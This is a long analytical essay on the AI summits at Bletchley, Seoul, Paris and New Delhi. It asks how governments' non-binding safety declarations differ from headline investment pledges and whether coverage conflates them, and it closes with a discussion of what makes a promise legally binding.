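# Investment Pledges and Safety Commitments at AI Summits: How to Tell Them Apart

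## The AI summits and what came out of them

Since November 2023, governments have held four international summits on artificial intelligence: at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. Each produced a summit declaration, a joint political text endorsed by governments that normally has no legal force. AI companies have also used the summits to make voluntary commitments, which are public promises that are not legally enforceable in themselves. Investment pledges became prominent in Paris. In an investment pledge, a company or fund announces that it intends to spend a stated sum on data centres, chips or power supply. The host government adds up the pledges and presents a headline total.

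Officials and journalists call both the declarations and the spending plans "commitments," but the two have different authors and are made public in different ways.

### From safety to action to impact

The British government convened the first meeting, the AI Safety Summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023. In 2018 a House of Lords committee had suggested a global summit on AI (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025), but the government called one only after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and amid worry that Britain's light-touch regulation might not be enough. The summit focused on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, says the series was meant to put the science of frontier risk on a firmer footing, build cooperation between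 states on dangers that cross borders, and give companies a venue for presenting and improving their safety frameworks. In these documents, a developer states which risks it tests for, which levels are intolerable and what it will do if a model reaches them.

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledge that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm." They resolve to identify the risks together and to build domestic policies suited to them. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration, which Ritchie and colleagues count as a first for a major declaration on AI safety, and New Zealand joined a year later. The declaration mentions investment only once, citing its accelerating pace as a reason why understanding the risks is urgent.

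Companies did not endorse the declaration. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) instead names ten of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It is a chair's statement, a summary the host issues in its own name, and it records that the companies and a smaller group of governments recognised the importance of bringing states and AI developers together.

South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It covered innovation and inclusion as well as safety, as the title of the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) shows. Leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the declaration; China was not among them. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a separate statement, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources in *The Seoul Declaration by countries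 attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). A group of AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to publish safety frameworks.

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and focused it on adopting and funding AI. It was held on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. France brought in more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had capped attendance at 100 people from 30. Laura Caroli observes in *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), that the size made consensus much harder but suited the French aim of attracting investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion for AI in France. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, then announced €200 billion for Europe, mostly from private pledges. Caroli reports that the companies that had signed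 up in Seoul used the stage to show new products. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, presentations of their safety frameworks took place in hotels around the city.

Caroli also writes that AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents, which is a slight overstatement. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) reproduces the Paris text as it stood three days before the summit. The participants commend the work of Bletchley and Seoul on AI safety and note the voluntary commitments made there. But the only risks they undertake to keep addressing are those to "information integrity", rather than risks of catastrophic harm.

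The United States and Britain refused to endorse even this, for largely different reasons. Caroli reports that a British spokesperson told the *Financial Times* the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". The second complaint has some merit, since a footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI. But the footnote also describes that limit as the approach of the earlier summits, whose declarations Britain had endorsed.

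Washington's reasons are known mostly from press reports and inference. According to Caroli, the US reportedly objected to too much multilateralism and to the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in *The Times* that the Americans had demanded a text with no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The 7 February version omits existential risk but mentions the other two. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he was "not here to talk about AI safety" and attacked burdensome regulation. Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, writes that the US and British governments both thought the statement would slow innovation and did too little on security, but this treats two different refusals as one.

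India held the fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first in the global South, and India wanted affordable access to computing power and wide use of AI in poorer countries. It also wanted to be recognized as a counterweight to the United States and China, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The United States and Britain endorsed the declaration this time, as did China and Russia. Frontier developers made separate voluntary commitments. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges, according to Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit draws $250 billion in infrastructure pledges* (2026).

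Bologa notes that the New Delhi declaration does not use the words "risk" or "safety", and the full text on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) confirms this. "Risk" and its compounds occur more than fifteen times in the Bletchley text. In the closest passage, headed "Secure and Trusted AI", governments recognise the importance of security in AI systems and point to voluntary industry measures, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks". Bologa slightly misquotes this passage. In her version the "potential security aspects remain important", but in the original, deepening the understanding of those aspects remains important, which is weaker. A word count does not measure policy, since a government can work on safety at home after endorsing a text that does not mention it. But the omission is hard to dismiss as evidence of what some ninety governments could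 agree to put in writing together.

| Summit | Host and aim | Governments behind the declaration | Governance outputs | Investment announcements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | United Kingdom: agreement on the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in 2024 | Bletchley Declaration; chair's statement on safety testing, naming ten AI companies | No sum in the declaration |
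| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom: safety together with innovation and inclusion | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | Seoul Declaration with annex; ministerial statement; companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments | No sum in the declaration |
| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair: adoption of AI and investment in France | 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, on a later count; not the US or UK | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; a coalition for sustainable AI that companies joined | €109 billion for France; €200 billion for Europe |
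| New Delhi, February 2026 | India: access to AI and its spread, above all in the global South | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | New Delhi Declaration; voluntary commitments by frontier developers | More than $250 billion for infrastructure, on the minister's figure |

### How governments write a declaration

Most of the work on a declaration happens before the summit. The organisers circulate a draft, the invited governments send comments, and the organisers revise it until enough governments can accept it. Little of this is public, but the EU has to agree its own position among its member states, and some of the documents from that process are available.

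The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes how the EU approved the Paris summit statement. In November 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, told the member states that it meant to take part in the summit and endorse any resulting statements. They authorised it to negotiate on 2 December. National delegations discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and sent written comments, and the Commission delivered the final version on 4 February. All delegations approved it in a written vote that closed on 6 February, four days before the summit. The copy circulated on 7 February still left the number of countries blank, opening with "Participants from XX countries".

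The New Delhi summit followed the same pattern. The Council of the European Union's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) contains the text as of 13 February, six days before the date on the declaration. That text matches the published version almost word for word, apart from a few spelling and grammar corrections. It has the placeholders A, B and C in place of the list of endorsers. Only the list of signatories was still open at the summit. Vaishnaw told reporters on 20 February that 70 countries had signed and that talks with others were continuing.

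The Council's papers classify both texts as non-binding instruments. A treaty binds a state because the state has consented to be bound, usually by signing and then ratifying it. Governments that endorse a summit declaration give no such consent, and they choose their verbs accordingly. At Bletchley they "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage". In New Delhi they mostly "take note of" initiatives, which does not commit them to anything. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the New Delhi text, which is only a few pages long.

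Governments use non-binding texts for practical reasons. Parliaments don't have to ratify them, so governments can finish one in a few months, and rivals can endorse it without giving anything up. Bologa thinks the New Delhi text drew broad support "by design", because it sets no hard expectations on testing, disclosure or liability. Such texts can still lead to further work. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, began with a decision at Bletchley.

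Governments don't negotiate or vote on each other's investment figures in this process. A company names a sum, or a minister adds up several and announces the total. In New Delhi, the wording of the declaration was settled by 13 February, and Vaishnaw gave his $250 billion figure at a press conference a week later. Neither that figure nor the word "investment" appears in the declaration. The sums behind it came from companies, including the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani. The host's own figure also varied. A document from India's Press Information Bureau records the minister's "strong optimism" that more than $200 billion was likely to arrive over two years, which is a forecast.

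Yet the public hears about the investment pledges and the declaration together. Vaishnaw gave the $250 billion figure and the number of signatories in a single sentence, quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *$250 Billion Infra Commitments Secured at AI Summit*. The headline of Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) pairs the declaration with "a $200 billion boost".

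### Why the counts of endorsers differ

Published counts of the countries that endorsed the Paris and New Delhi texts differ because governments keep joining after a summit closes and some writers count international organisations as countries.

The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58 signatory countries on the day of the Paris summit. The Indian news site ThePrint also reported 58 countries, "in addition to" the EU and the African Union, which makes 60 signatories. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* later listed 63 signatories, made up of 61 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, so three more countries had apparently joined. Caroli's figure of 61 "countries and regional blocs" is probably this later count of countries, mislabelled.

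Reported totals for the New Delhi declaration differ because countries kept endorsing it after the first count. On 21 February, Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsers: 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, and three days later IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) put the total at 91. The foreign ministry's list now has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bologa's "some 91 countries" therefore includes two endorsers that are not countries.

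### The next summit

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in the series at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates is to host the next one in 2028. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) surveys several AI meetings from the summer of 2026 that belong to separate processes, including a UN dialogue, also at Palexpo, and a large conference in Shanghai.

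The Swiss theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and one of its two priorities is the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI, so the language of safety has returned, at least in the summit's stated aims. The Swiss Federal Council also undertakes, in *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), that sponsors' contributions will not influence the summit's direction, agenda or political outcomes. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the Swiss parliament, wants much more. Writing in *Parldigi direkt* in late November, Andrey (2026) called for an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, as already exists for nuclear energy and large banks, and for independent testing of models that their makers now largely check themselves.

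## What it means to conflate investment with governance, and whether it happens

Critics of the Paris and New Delhi summits complain that investment took the place of governance there. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, see in both "a clear move away from governance and safety toward innovation". After Paris, Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, objected to governments that want to put more billions into AI and loosen the rules at the same time. The two lead AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems. Behind complaints like these is often the charge that officials, or the journalists who report on them, conflate the two kinds of promise. That can mean any of four things:

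- Officials announce safety promises and investment pledges at the same event.
- Officials or journalists list both under the one word "commitments".
- Someone offers the investment total as proof that the summit succeeded at governance.
- A government relaxes its rules, or promises to, in exchange for investment.

To conflate investment with governance is to treat them as the same thing. People do this when they use one word for both kinds of promise, or when they count money as evidence of good governance. Putting both announcements on one summit programme doesn't conflate them. A trade ministry can sign an environmental agreement and an export contract on the same day without anybody mistaking one for the other. Nor does a government conflate them when it gives up rules in exchange for investment, since it has to know which is which to agree on terms. That exchange may still be bad policy,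 even worse than confusing the two.

The claim about a shared event is easy to support. Macron and von der Leyen announced their investment totals around the Paris summit, and Vaishnaw announced his in New Delhi, while the Bletchley and Seoul declarations came without such totals. Testing the other three claims requires looking at what people wrote and said.

### One word for two kinds of promise

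On 2 March 2026, nine days after the New Delhi summit closed, the Indian government summed up the results in a closing statement. The full title of Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a page on a government website, includes the phrase "Landmark Global Declaration and Major AI Investment Commitments", which uses "commitments" only for the investments. That is fair, because in the declaration's text on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs, the endorsing governments call themselves "committed" just once, to "advancing our shared aspirations".

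The news agency ANI turned the statement into a dispatch, which The Tribune published as *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with landmark global declarations* (2026). Its first sentence lists a declaration and "major investment commitments aimed at shaping the future of artificial intelligence" together as outcomes of the summit, without distinguishing the role of governments from that of data-centre builders. The rest of the dispatch covers the outcomes separately, so a careful reader can work out who promised what. It gives the declaration and its 92 endorsers, then the voluntary commitments of 13 AI developers, and in the next paragraph the more than $200 billion of expected investment, with the main companies and their sums.

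Using the same words for investment and governance makes them easier to conflate. ANI calls both the investments and the developers' promises "commitments". It uses "pledged" for the $110 billion Reliance promised for a seven-year construction programme, and "pledges" for some 250,000 entries in an "AI responsibility campaign" that won India a Guinness World Record, each of which took a member of the public a few minutes at most.

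IANS, another agency, seems to have worked from the same statement, but its wording is more confusing. The Morung Express' *Over $200 billion to be infused in creating AI-related infra in India* (2026) opens with the $200 billion and says in the same sentence that the summit concluded with "forward-looking commitments" to a shared vision of responsible AI. ANI puts that phrase at the very end, far from the investment figure. Someone who read only the IANS opening could well think that the $200 billion was part of a promise about responsible AI. This is the clearest case of conflation by wording in the coverage compared here, and it results mostly from the order of the clauses.

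Nolan, reporting for *Fortune*, covers much the same material under separate headings for the declaration, the developers' commitments and the investment. She describes the declaration as broad and thin on detail, reports a mixed response to the developers' commitments, and calls the business side "considerably more successful, at least from the Indian perspective". She too writes of "major investment commitments", but her readers can still tell the promises apart, so the shared word alone doesn't show that a text confuses its readers.

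Even so, her report has two weak spots. One is the heading "A pair of safety commitments". The developers promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, and to strengthen testing in neglected languages and cultures. Both promises are useful, but neither addresses the dangers that the Bletchley summit focused on. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that risks such as loss of control were discussed urgently in the corridors but "didn't make it to the official outcome".

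The other is the remark that the week was "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments", which makes the investment look firm. Nolan says that the declaration is non-binding and the developers' promises are voluntary, but she doesn't say whether the investment pledges are binding. In *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit* (2026), Nachiappan, a researcher on South Asia at the National University of Singapore, writes that the investment figures "remain pledges rather than binding commitments" and values them as market signals. Like Nolan, Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the governance principles as "voluntary, non-binding" but calls the investment pledges simply "corporate commitments".

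| Text | Words for the governance promises | Words for the spending | Which side it describes as non-binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANI dispatch in The Tribune | "landmark global declaration"; developers' "Commitments" | "investment commitments"; "financial pledges"; "expected" | Neither the declaration nor the spending |
| Nolan | "nonbinding agreement"; "voluntary agreements" | "investment commitments"; "pledged"; "expected" | Governance only |
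| Deccan Chronicle | "shared global vision"; "guidelines and principles" | "investment commitments"; "corporate commitments" | Governance only |
| Nachiappan | "soft instruments" | "pledges"; "market signals" | Both |

The more common fault is that reporters warn readers a summit declaration has no legal force, but rarely give the same warning about an investment pledge.

This comparison covers a handful of texts about one summit and doesn't measure public confusion. Readers may understand the facts despite a clumsy headline, or misunderstand a careful article because they only skim it. A researcher could test this by giving one group the IANS opening and another group Nolan's article, then asking both groups who promised what to whom.

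### The total as proof of success

The stronger charge is that officials cite the investment total as proof that a summit succeeded at governance. Vaishnaw is the obvious official to test this on, because he announced the Indian total.

At the press conference on 20 February, he called the summit a "grand success". According to The Tribune's *Vaishnaw*, he presented the pledges, $250 billion for infrastructure and $20 billion in venture capital, as a "strong vote of global confidence" in India's technological leadership. Asianet Newsable (2026) quotes him as saying that the numbers mattered less than the world's confidence "in India's role in the new AI age". This is a claim about India's standing with investors, which a large total supports, at least if the pledges are sincere.

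He measured the declaration by its number of signatures. The Pioneer's *AI summit draws $250 bn infra commitments* reports him comparing about 60 in Paris with more than 70 so far in New Delhi, and probably more than 80 by the end. On safety, he told reporters that India had planned one AI safety institute and now had 12 working as a network. He favoured things that can be counted, and a count of signatures doesn't show what the signatories agreed to do. But he counted money and signatures separately, and in these remarks he did not claim that $250 billion proves good governance.

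Press coverage came closer to conflating the two. Tech Wire Asia (2026) says the New Delhi summit had some symbolic weight because it was held in the global South, and that the investment pledges "made clear this was more than symbolism". The writer doesn't claim that the summit governed anything well, but does use private spending to show that it was serious, even though governments set up this series of meetings to deal with risk.

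The Arunachal Times, a regional paper from north-eastern India, is more cautious about the investment total but still judges the summit by it. It says the summit's true success will depend on "whether investors honour their commitments" and work together for AI's wider benefits. It is sensible to ask whether the money arrives, and it would be just as sensible to ask whether governments carry out their declaration and developers keep their promises. Nachiappan does raise that question, and wants a timetable for carrying out the declaration because summits tend to produce "soft instruments and ambitious pledges with uneven follow-through".

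It is hard, then, to show that anyone here strictly conflates investment with governance. But some writers judge the summit by its investment pledges and don't assess its governance. A reader who sees "success" in the headline may assume that the governance succeeded too.

Funding can itself be a governance result, which makes the charge of conflating investment with governance harder to apply. In Paris, Macron launched Current AI, a foundation backed by several governments, philanthropies and companies. It is meant to widen access to good datasets, pay for open-source tools that make AI systems more transparent, and measure AI's social and environmental effects. Mike Bracken, a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, praised it in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* because, in his experience, the government events that matter are those that lead to "institutions, money, change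 and delivery". Müller and Spielkamp also welcomed Current AI, although they disliked most of the summit's spending announcements.

Bracken is right that a funded institution is worth more than statements of support, but this depends on what the money pays for. A fund for measuring AI's effects on society is governance spending, though its funders may still steer it in their own direction, as Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned in the same article. A data centre built for commercial customers is not governance spending. A headline total for a country's AI investment doesn't separate the two.

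### Investment in exchange for lighter rules

A stated bargain would be easy to recognise, because an investor or a government would say that a specific investment depended on repealing a particular law. A weaker possibility is coincidence, where the investment and the deregulation only happened at about the same time. Between these, a government that badly wants an AI industry may court investors and cut rules for that same reason, without having promised either in exchange for the other.

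At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance made the argument on which such a bargain would rest: "Excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" (quoted in Computer Weekly). *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that he also said restricting AI would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in decades. He wanted international rules that foster AI instead of strangling it, and criticised EU laws on data protection and online platforms. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* (DeepLearning.AI) counts him among the critics who argued that too much regulation could hamper investment in Europe without making people safer.

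Vance was claiming that more rules lead to less investment, but he made no offer. He didn't say that American companies would spend a particular sum if Europe dropped a particular law, and the French and European totals weren't his to offer.

The European side moved in the direction he wanted. Macron and Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, indicated that the EU would simplify its rules. "We have to cut red tape – and we will," said von der Leyen, who also announced the €200 billion. Shortly after the summit, the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI systems. Someone who believes that lighter rules were traded for investment can point to this sequence, from the warning about regulation to the withdrawal of the directive.

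The history before the summit weakens that reading. Kraus points out that France had been questioning the liability directive well before Donald Trump's election in November 2024. In late 2023, it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, the main European law on AI. France had proposed such rules only 18 months earlier. In between, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and the French company Mistral had raised €105 million. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and one of Mistral's founders, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral". The French government had its own reasons for wanting both investment and lighter rules long before Vance came to Paris.

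Vance's premise is also open to dispute. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Computer Weekly that she often asks people to list the laws that stand in the way of progress, and that in many areas there are none or the existing ones are too weak to deal with the problem. The order of events counts against the strongest version of his claim. When Macron announced €109 billion in the run-up to the summit, the AI Act was already law and the Commission had not yet withdrawn the liability directive, so European rules evidently didn't stop investors from making very large pledges. The rules may still have put off other investors, and some of those who pledged may have expected them to soften. A pledge also costs much less than a data centre, but a law that "kills" an industry should have had a more visible effect.

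Müller and Spielkamp paraphrase the mood in Paris as a wish for bigger AI and infrastructure and a belief that "we should ease the regulatory grip". They note that Vance said he liked the summit's "deregulatory flavor". They describe expansion and deregulation as policies that the same people favour, which fits the evidence better than the idea that one was exchanged for the other.

In New Delhi there was at least a written link between governance and investment. Alongside the summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, and signed a joint statement with the United States on an "AI Opportunity Partnership". Nachiappan calls these "targeted strategic bargains" and writes that they explicitly tied AI governance to data-centre investment, critical minerals and joint research. He doesn't report that India gave up any rule in return, and he thinks India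 didn't want a binding global regime in the first place. A document that covers both governance and investment shows that the negotiators saw a connection, but it shows a trade only if it makes one conditional on the other.

#### The White House event of September 2026

A safety pact and data-centre expansion came up together again on 29 September 2026, at a White House lunch for technology executives. The lunch was not part of the international summit series, but it raises the same question. Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page text on internal controls and outside audits. Trump then spoke to reporters for half an hour with the executives behind him, and repeated his support for building data centres quickly.

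Reuters covered the safety accord and data centre expansion in one report, which newspapers ran under different headlines. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) presents the executives as supporting both. In the article itself, only Trump speaks in favour of data centres, though the executives presumably agree with him. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* is an earlier version of the report, and its headline mentions only the accord. It also describes the accord's four layers of controls, none of which concerns data centres.

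With congressional elections five weeks away, Trump was asked on the driveway whether his support for data centres could hurt Republicans. Many communities oppose the centres because of their demand for electricity and their effect on bills. Trump answered that the companies would make communities "happy" and would be making "massive contributions" to them, but he gave no sum or date. This was a third kind of promise, which Trump made on the companies' behalf, separate from the safety accord and from any investment pledge.

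*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) comes closest to describing a deal. Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and writes that the accord makes self-regulation the official response to a run of alarming safety failures. On this reading, the companies accept some controls and the government leaves them free to grow. Other reporting gives this reading some support. Trump praises the executives' "tremendous self-policing" and the "unbelievable growth" he expects from their technology in the Associated Press account, *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The Straits Times reports that Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump.

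All this shows friendly relations between the president and the companies, but not that one side set a condition and the other met it. Trump supported data centres before the lunch, which is why Reuters wrote that he "reiterated" his support. The accord also refers to future "laws or regulations", as Basu notes, so the companies didn't obtain a promise that Washington would not regulate them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as complete.

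Reuters also cited its mid-September poll with Ipsos, in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. These answers don't show whether people confuse safety promises with investment, but they suggest that promises of growth hadn't calmed respondents.

### Whether investment crowds out safety work

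Investment could hurt safety work by taking its place, even if nobody confuses the two or strikes a bargain between them. According to this crowding-out argument, attention at a summit is limited and the host gains more from investment than from safety agreements, so investment announcements displace safety work. The argument's final premise is that observers then judge the summit by the total announced, which gives the next host a reason to do the same.

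The premise that attention is limited is the easiest to support. Alanoca and Okolo report that the New Delhi summit kept civil-society groups out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies attended. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, made this complaint on a panel held in a distant room, in the last slot of the last day. But the summits have also grown, to a recorded 600,000 participants in New Delhi, and researchers have built up their own meetings around them. Alanoca and Okolo name several, including AI Safety Connect. Many of the people Computer Weekly interviewed after the Paris summit thought the fringe events were among its best parts.

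So there is more room for safety than there used to be, but much of it is in side events, which can't add text to a declaration. Leaders' time and main-stage slots are still scarce. But what happens on the main stage can't easily remove text from a declaration, since governments had settled the wording of the New Delhi one before the summit opened. If investment displaced safety from that text, it did so months earlier, when the host chose its priorities.

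The host has a clear interest in investment because a data centre is on its own territory, whereas every country benefits from a safer model, including those that did nothing to bring it about. Nachiappan lists attracting investment as one of India's three strategic aims for the summit, along with bringing the global South together and shaping international norms.

But many poorer countries would disagree with the assumption that investment and governance are rivals, because for them access to computing power is itself a governance aim. The "Democratizing AI Resources" section of the New Delhi declaration calls affordable access critical if all countries are to develop and use AI. Nolan reports that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, told the summit that every government and hospital that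 relies on AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button". For countries such as India or Kenya, a summit that discussed only the dangers of frontier models would have left out the question of who gets to use them.

This is a good objection to anyone who treats all talk of infrastructure as a distraction, but it doesn't make every investment pledge a form of governance. Under a public programme meant to lower the cost of computing and widen access to it, the Indian government has provided more than 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and was adding another 20,000. The private pledges are much larger and come with no such aim. OpenAI, for instance, agreed to be the first customer of the Indian company TCS's new data-centre business. The centres will be built in India, but whether Indian researchers can afford to use them depends on prices and contracts. The declaration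 covers neither, and the charter on access that it takes note of is "voluntary and non-binding".

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that investment pledges displaced safety. Safety did lose ground at the summits as the investment totals grew. Some policymakers told Nolan that Paris had begun a shift from governance to commerce, and that New Delhi often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. But safety also lost ground where nobody was adding up investment pledges. The G7's statement on AI from its 2025 summit in Canada doesn't contain the word "safety". At the 2024 Munich Security Conference, AI companies signed an accord to protect elections from AI-generated deception. It expired at the end of that year, and the 2025 conference made no effort to replace it. NATO began to stress rapid adoption of AI. Kraus, who collected these cases, reports no headline investment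 total from any of the three.

Kraus attributes the retreat mainly to politics. The Trump administration distrusted international rules and suspected that "AI safety" was often a cover for left-wing social policy. Competition with China made caution look like a disadvantage. Companies lobbied against regulation, and their growing revenues strengthened their case. France had changed course before any of this. If Kraus is right, removing the investment announcements from the Paris programme would have done little for safety.

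Some of his causes do involve investment. France turned against rules for general-purpose models partly to protect a young company that was raising money, and governments that fear falling behind want data centres as well as lighter rules. The hope of investment may therefore have weakened safety policy over several years, through decisions that national governments made outside the summits. This version of the crowding-out argument is more plausible, but it makes the summit announcements a symptom of the weakening rather than its cause.

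Defenders of the New Delhi summit can also point to its endorsers, who included the United States, Britain and China. The United States did not endorse the outcome of the Paris summit, and the Indian government made this comparison itself, according to Deccan Chronicle. If big investment totals displaced governance, an agreement this broad would be surprising.

The endorsements are a real diplomatic gain, but they are little evidence about crowding out. Paris and New Delhi both had very large investment totals, yet the United States refused the Paris text and accepted the New Delhi one, so the totals can't explain the difference. The content of the texts probably explains more of it. The New Delhi declaration commits its signatories to little, and Michael Kratsios, who led White House science policy, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his speech at the summit. Under a different president,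 the United States had joined China in endorsing the Bletchley text, which was full of warnings about risk and came with no investment total.

Some observers judge a summit by the total investment pledged, but many don't. Tech Wire Asia and The Arunachal Times lean toward doing so. Nolan and Nachiappan don't, and neither did the specialists Nolan quotes. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI risk, thought it a good sign "that there were any commitments at all" from the developers and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

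However, the timing favoured coverage of the investment. Vaishnaw announced the $250 billion on Friday, 20 February, and told reporters that details of the declaration would follow after the summit. The text came out late on Saturday, so for more than a day journalists could report the investment figure but not the text of the declaration. Nachiappan, whose brief is dated the following Monday, could already quote the totals but still described the declaration as "yet to be finalised".

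## What makes a promise binding

Lawyers call a promise binding if it creates a legal duty under a treaty, a statute or a contract. The everyday meaning is broader and covers any promise that sounds serious. A promise can be legally binding even if its exact requirements are unclear, no one can punish a breach, and no one believes it will be kept.

### Four properties of a promise

It helps to keep four properties apart:

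- A promise is binding if the promisor has a legal duty to keep it.
- It is enforceable if someone has the power and standing to impose a consequence for a breach.
- It is precise if an outsider could tell whether the promisor has kept it.
- It is credible if the people who hear it have good reason to expect the promisor to keep it.

An ordinary mortgage has all four, which may be why people run them together. Other promises have only one or two.

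The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 was a binding treaty in which the parties, including Germany, Italy and Japan, renounced war as an instrument of national policy. But it set up no court or penalties, and it left unclear what counted as self-defence. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931.

In 1970 the UN General Assembly called on rich countries to raise their official aid to 0.7% of national product by the middle of the decade. Anyone with the aid statistics can check whether a country has met that target. But it was only a recommendation that no one could enforce, and most donors have never reached the figure.

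In July 2012 Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. He named no sum or date, and investors could not have sued him for breaking the promise. They still believed him, and borrowing costs in Spain and Italy fell. The bank had the means to keep the promise, because it could create as many euros as it liked, and a reason to keep it, because it had no future without the currency. It has never had to use the bond-buying programme it announced that September.

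Enforcement without a legal duty is rarer, but it happened with English gambling debts. From 1845 until 2007 the courts would not make a gambler pay. But a committee at Tattersalls, the horse auctioneers, heard disputes about bets and reported defaulters to the Jockey Club, which could ban them from racecourses. Such a system needs fairly precise promises, because the people enforcing them have to be able to tell when one has been broken.

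### When a joint text binds states

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". It may consist of one document or several. A treaty in force binds its parties, and they must carry it out in good faith. This basic rule is known as *pacta sunt servanda*, Latin for "agreements must be kept". France and the United States, among others, have never become parties to the Convention. However, the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states, applies the same definition as customary law, which binds states whether or not they are parties to the Convention.

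The definition doesn't settle the hard cases. Two governments can agree on something in writing without intending to create legal duties, and such an agreement isn't a treaty. So a court has to determine whether they intended to be bound. It can't rely on asking them, because by the time a case reaches court, one of them will usually deny that it did.

The Court set out its approach in a dispute between Greece and Turkey over the Aegean seabed. The two prime ministers met in Brussels on 31 May 1975 and gave the press a joint communiqué, which neither had signed or initialled. It said they had "decided" that the Court should resolve the dispute. Greece brought a case on its own the next year and cited the communiqué as Turkey's consent. Turkey answered that a joint communiqué is not an agreement under international law.

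The International Court of Justice (1978) did not accept that answer. It knew of no rule that prevents a communiqué from being an international agreement, and said it must look above all at the "actual terms" and the "particular circumstances" in which the two sides drew it up. Both counted against Greece. The prime ministers had used the same communiqué to bring forward a meeting of experts on the seabed, which would be odd if they had already agreed that either side could go straight to court. For months beforehand, the two governments had written to each other about submitting the dispute jointly, under a special agreement they had yet to draft. Greece still called such an agreement "necessary" after the Brussels meeting.

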